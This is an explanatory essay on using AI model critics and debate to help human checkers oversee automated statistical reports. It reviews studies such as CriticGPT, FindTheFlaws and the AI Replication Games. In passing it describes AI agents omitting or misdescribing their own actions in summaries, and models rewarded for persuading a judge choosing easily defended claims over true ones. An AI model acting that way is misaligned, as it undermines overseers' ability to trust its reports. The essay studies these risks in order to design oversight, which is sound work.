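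The software that runs the AI system should write these records automatically, because the agent's own summary may omit or misdescribe what it did. *p-hacking-skills* shows that this is practical. The package never reports the best result of a search without a complete list of the analyses it tried, and it stores digital fingerprints of the files so that an outsider can detect later changes. It also repeats the whole search on data with no effect to measure how often the search would do as well by chance. In one example, the best analysis had a p-value of 0.001, but the same search found a result at least that significant in 64% of datasets with no effect.

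Patient records are confidential, so a health authority may not be able to send everything to an outside overseer. It can run checks that need individual data on its own computers, as Metacheck allows. The authority could also require every automated report to include an appendix with the list of analyses, the baseline scores and the shrinkage settings, none of which contain patient data. The list of analyses matters most, because an overseer cannot get it any other way.

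## Model critics working with human checkers

A health authority can use a model as a critic that writes objections to a report, and leave a statistician or manager to weigh them and decide whether the report is sound. This helps only if the critic raises objections that the person would have missed, and the person can tell which are right.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Checking an objection can take much less work than finding the flaw. Suppose a hospital's staff rota has to satisfy 200 rules. A manager looking for a broken rule may have to check all 200, but if a critic says the rota breaks rule 137, the manager only has to check that one. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI make this argument in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* and compare it to the idea in computer science that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. One of their test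 tasks was a logic puzzle in which a critique named a single condition the answer violated.

This saves work only on the objections a critic raises. If it raises none, the manager still has to check all 200 rules to be sure the rota is sound. Dismissing a wrong objection can also take longer than confirming a right one. If a critic flags that the clinic report didn't adjust for whether patients live alone, someone has to work out whether adjusting for it would have changed the results.

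If people struggle to judge an objection, a model could criticise the objection too. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that each further round of criticism moves a person's attention from details to general principles, which are easier to judge. That might help with a dispute about whether 20 tests need a correction, but probably not with one about Clinic A's shrinkage target, which depends on a detail, the kind of patients the clinic treats.

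### Critics of summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues tested model critics on summaries of stories and articles. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had hidden. People looking for flaws found the hidden one 27% of the time by themselves and 45% of the time when they could also see up to eight critiques by a model. People with critiques took little extra time.

To check whether people were simply accepting the model's suggestions, the writers of the misleading summaries judged whether each objection was valid. They approved 71% of the objections from people with a critic and 73% from people without one. But people with a critic raised more objections of both kinds. Valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and mistaken ones from about 0.23 to about 0.39.

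A critic can help in this way only with flaws it can describe, and these models were worse at describing flaws than at recognising a poor summary.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested model critics on code that ChatGPT had written. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and rate critiques of the altered code, then used the ratings to train a critic called CriticGPT. The programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code, but CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the programmers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the programmers wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the libraries.

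They also compared people, CriticGPT and the two together on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself.

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The programmers improved CriticGPT's precision but not its recall. They started from its comments, which they often kept unchanged or deleted, and less often added their own. This is a reasonable way to remove invented bugs, but it will rarely uncover a bug that CriticGPT missed.

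OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, which should contain more errors than average. About three quarters of the flags didn't lead to a much lower rating. CriticGPT was based on GPT-4, so current critics probably invent fewer problems.

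### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critic can persuade a person to reject a bad report without finding what is wrong with it. Most oversight experiments can't detect this, because they only measure whether the judge reaches the right verdict. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that such success may not carry over to harder problems, and that researchers need worked answers in which experts have marked the errors. They also warn that a model rewarded for persuading a judge may choose the claim that is easiest to defend over the one most likely to be true. A critic of the clinic report might similarly complain that 40 clinics is a small sample, which sounds convincing, and leave out the shrinkage target, which takes longer to explain.

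*FindTheFlaws* provides about 2,400 usable items marked by experts. Its 2026 version reports how well eight models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4, identified the specific errors.

| Material | Usable items | Best model identified the error | Experts identified the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 222 | 80% | 34% |
| Answers to difficult science questions | 382 | 69% | Not tested |
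| Answers to problems based on theorems | 190 | 87% | Not tested |
| Python programs, with arguments about them | 1,266 | 77% | 60% |
| US law | 40 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban, an invented language | 120 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 212 | 82% | 85% |

Little of this material is quantitative. Theorem-based problems make up 8% of the items, and some of the science answers also involve calculations. All the items answer set questions or solve set programming problems, so none resembles a report that analyses a dataset and chooses its own baselines and subgroups. The results are therefore weak evidence about the four flaws.

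In part of the Python material, experts did a job much like that of someone checking a critic. They judged arguments about whether a program was correct. They were good at telling whether an argument reached the right verdict. But when an argument reached the right verdict with faulty reasoning, they identified the fault only 26% of the time, while the best model did so 40% of the time. The experts often disagreed with one another about these arguments, so some of the faults may have been ambiguous.

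A manager who already distrusts the clinic report could make the same mistake. If a critic flags the p-value of 0.03 as miscalculated, the manager might accept the criticism because the finding really is unsound. The analysts would recalculate the p-value, get 0.03 again and conclude that nothing was wrong.

### Debates in front of a human judge

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* with 507 people who judged claims about unfamiliar technology. About half started with a false belief about the topic. When people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong as often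 as right, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is good evidence that hearing both sides is better than hearing one, but 57.6% is low for a choice between two answers. The percentages fit 38 and 53 people out of 92 answering correctly. If all 92 had guessed by flipping a coin, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that increase was 1.0, so it isn't evidence of a benefit.

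Debate was less reliable when models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. An authority therefore can't assume that adding a debate will improve an automated overseer.

Carro and colleagues review earlier studies, which found that debate helped most when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't. Without that advantage, it often did no better than letting the judge answer directly. This is a reason to give a critic the logs and code even if the manager will read only the report. The critic can then quote, for example, a line that lists 20 subgroup tests.

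### Teams checking social science papers

The AI Replication Games are the closest experiment to a statistician checking a report with a model's help. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team received a published paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code and data, and propose further tests of the findings.

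Human-only teams couldn't use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and weren't allowed to read the paper, data or code themselves. A major error was one that could affect the paper's estimates.

| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
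| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Access to ChatGPT didn't help teams reproduce results, and teams that had it found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. After adjusting for differences such as the teams' skills, the p-value for the gap in major errors was 0.006. The gap in minor errors could easily be due to chance. Results varied a lot within each group, and the human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata did especially well, so the average of 1.70 doesn't describe a typical team. On average, teams missed 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about.

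It isn't clear why ChatGPT lowered the number of major errors found. Participants became co-authors regardless of how well their team did, so some may have left the difficult work to ChatGPT. But that explanation doesn't fit well with the fact that AI-assisted teams that used it more tended to find more errors, though that difference wasn't statistically significant either. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) emphasises that AI-led teams were particularly weak on code that ran properly but handled the data in a conceptually wrong way. A wrong shrinkage target is an error of this kind.

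The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published results include no round with newer models. The 37% is certainly out of date as a measure of what AI can reproduce. In the 2026 test by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex both reproduced a large share of the results, and Claude Code did significantly better. In a new round, AI-led teams might well reproduce more results than the other teams. It is harder to predict whether people with a current model would find more major errors than people without one.

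*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a more recent experiment on a narrower task, found a benefit. Participants reviewed debt cases in which a court may rule for the creditor because the debtor never responded. With an AI assistant, their precision rose or stayed the same on every legal requirement, and their recall did so on six of seven. Accuracy rose most on facts such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment, where the assistant alone did much better than unaided people. A reviewer can confirm such facts by looking at the right page, so a critic should help most with them.

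### Which of the four flaws a person can confirm

The wrong baseline is the easiest flaw to confirm in the clinic report. A manager can confirm it in seconds if the critic's output includes the constant rule's 85% score and a quote from the page that gives the share of readmissions among the test cases.

The invented confidence measure is nearly as easy to check, because the manager can see that the report gives no calculation for the "92%". If the critic is wrong and a calculation exists, the analysts can produce it.

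With the logs, a manager can easily confirm that one subgroup was selected from 20, but without them the manager can't judge whether the critic's suspicion is right. Survivorship bias is harder to understand. A manager may need an example to see why calling patients a week after discharge makes the calls look effective, but the report's methods section should show when the nurses called.

When shrinkage is misused, the hard part is judging what the target should be. If a critic objects that Clinic A's target should be 28% instead of 15%, the manager can easily redo the calculation, but that doesn't show that 28% is right. A statistician who has never visited the region may not know either. The best judge could be a nurse who knows which clinics take similar patients.

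A good critic can make this objection easier to check by adding evidence that a statistician can verify in a few minutes. Suppose the region has eight heart-failure clinics with 20 patients each, and 45 of those 160 patients returned, or 28%. If these clinics were no different from the rest, each clinic's raw rate would vary around 15% with a standard deviation of √80, or 8.9 points, and the average of eight such rates would have a standard deviation of √(80 ÷ 8), or 3.2 points. An average of 28% is four standard deviations above 15%, so a single target of 15% is very unlikely to suit these clinics.

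The manager should still ask how the critic chose the eight clinics. If it tried hundreds of groupings and reported the most striking one, its objection has the same fault as the report's third finding. That worry would go away if the critic used a list of heart-failure clinics that was made before the analysis.

### Over-reliance and wasted time

People often trust a system too much once they know it is usually right. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments in which people judged answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult questions with the model, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were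 wrong.

The same paper describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As model critics overtake statisticians at finding errors, adding a person could therefore make the results worse. However, the review covered many kinds of task and found no overall loss in the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

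How much a human checker adds depends on how well they can tell the critic's right objections from its wrong ones. Suppose a critic finds, on average, 90% of the four flaws in the clinic report and also makes four wrong objections. Suppose also that a statistician accepts 90% of the right objections and 25% of the wrong ones, while a manager who can't tell them apart accepts 60% of both.

| | Flaws identified, out of 4 | Wrong objections accepted | Precision |
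|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 3.6 | 4.0 | 47% |
| Critic and statistician | 3.2 | 1.0 | 76% |
| Critic and manager | 2.2 | 2.4 | 47% |

The statistician gives up a little recall for much better precision. The manager loses 40% of the flaws the critic found and gains no precision. The table leaves out flaws that the statistician and manager notice themselves, and counting those would help the statistician more.

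The authority can find out which kind of checker it has by slipping objections it knows are wrong into the critic's list. A checker who accepts these as readily as the correct ones shouldn't decide which objections to act on. To reduce over-reliance on the critic, the statistician could also write down objections before seeing the critic's. Otherwise the statistician may only sort the critic's comments, as the programmers mostly did with CriticGPT's.

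Scientists who rated criticisms of Nature-family papers took nine and a half minutes per objection. At that pace, even a good checker would need 72 minutes for the 7.6 objections in the example, including 38 minutes on the wrong ones. Checking 1,000 such reports would take about 1,200 hours.

A shorter list would save time but contain fewer of the real flaws. McAleese and colleagues built a system that can adjust this balance. It generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one that scored highest on predicted rating plus a bonus for each additional comment. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that covered more real problems but also included more invented ones. They didn't know which setting would help people most. For the health authority, the best setting probably depends on who reads the list. A statistician who can quickly dismiss a wrong objection should get a long list, while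 a manager would do better with a few objections that come with the page, log entry or calculation needed to check them.
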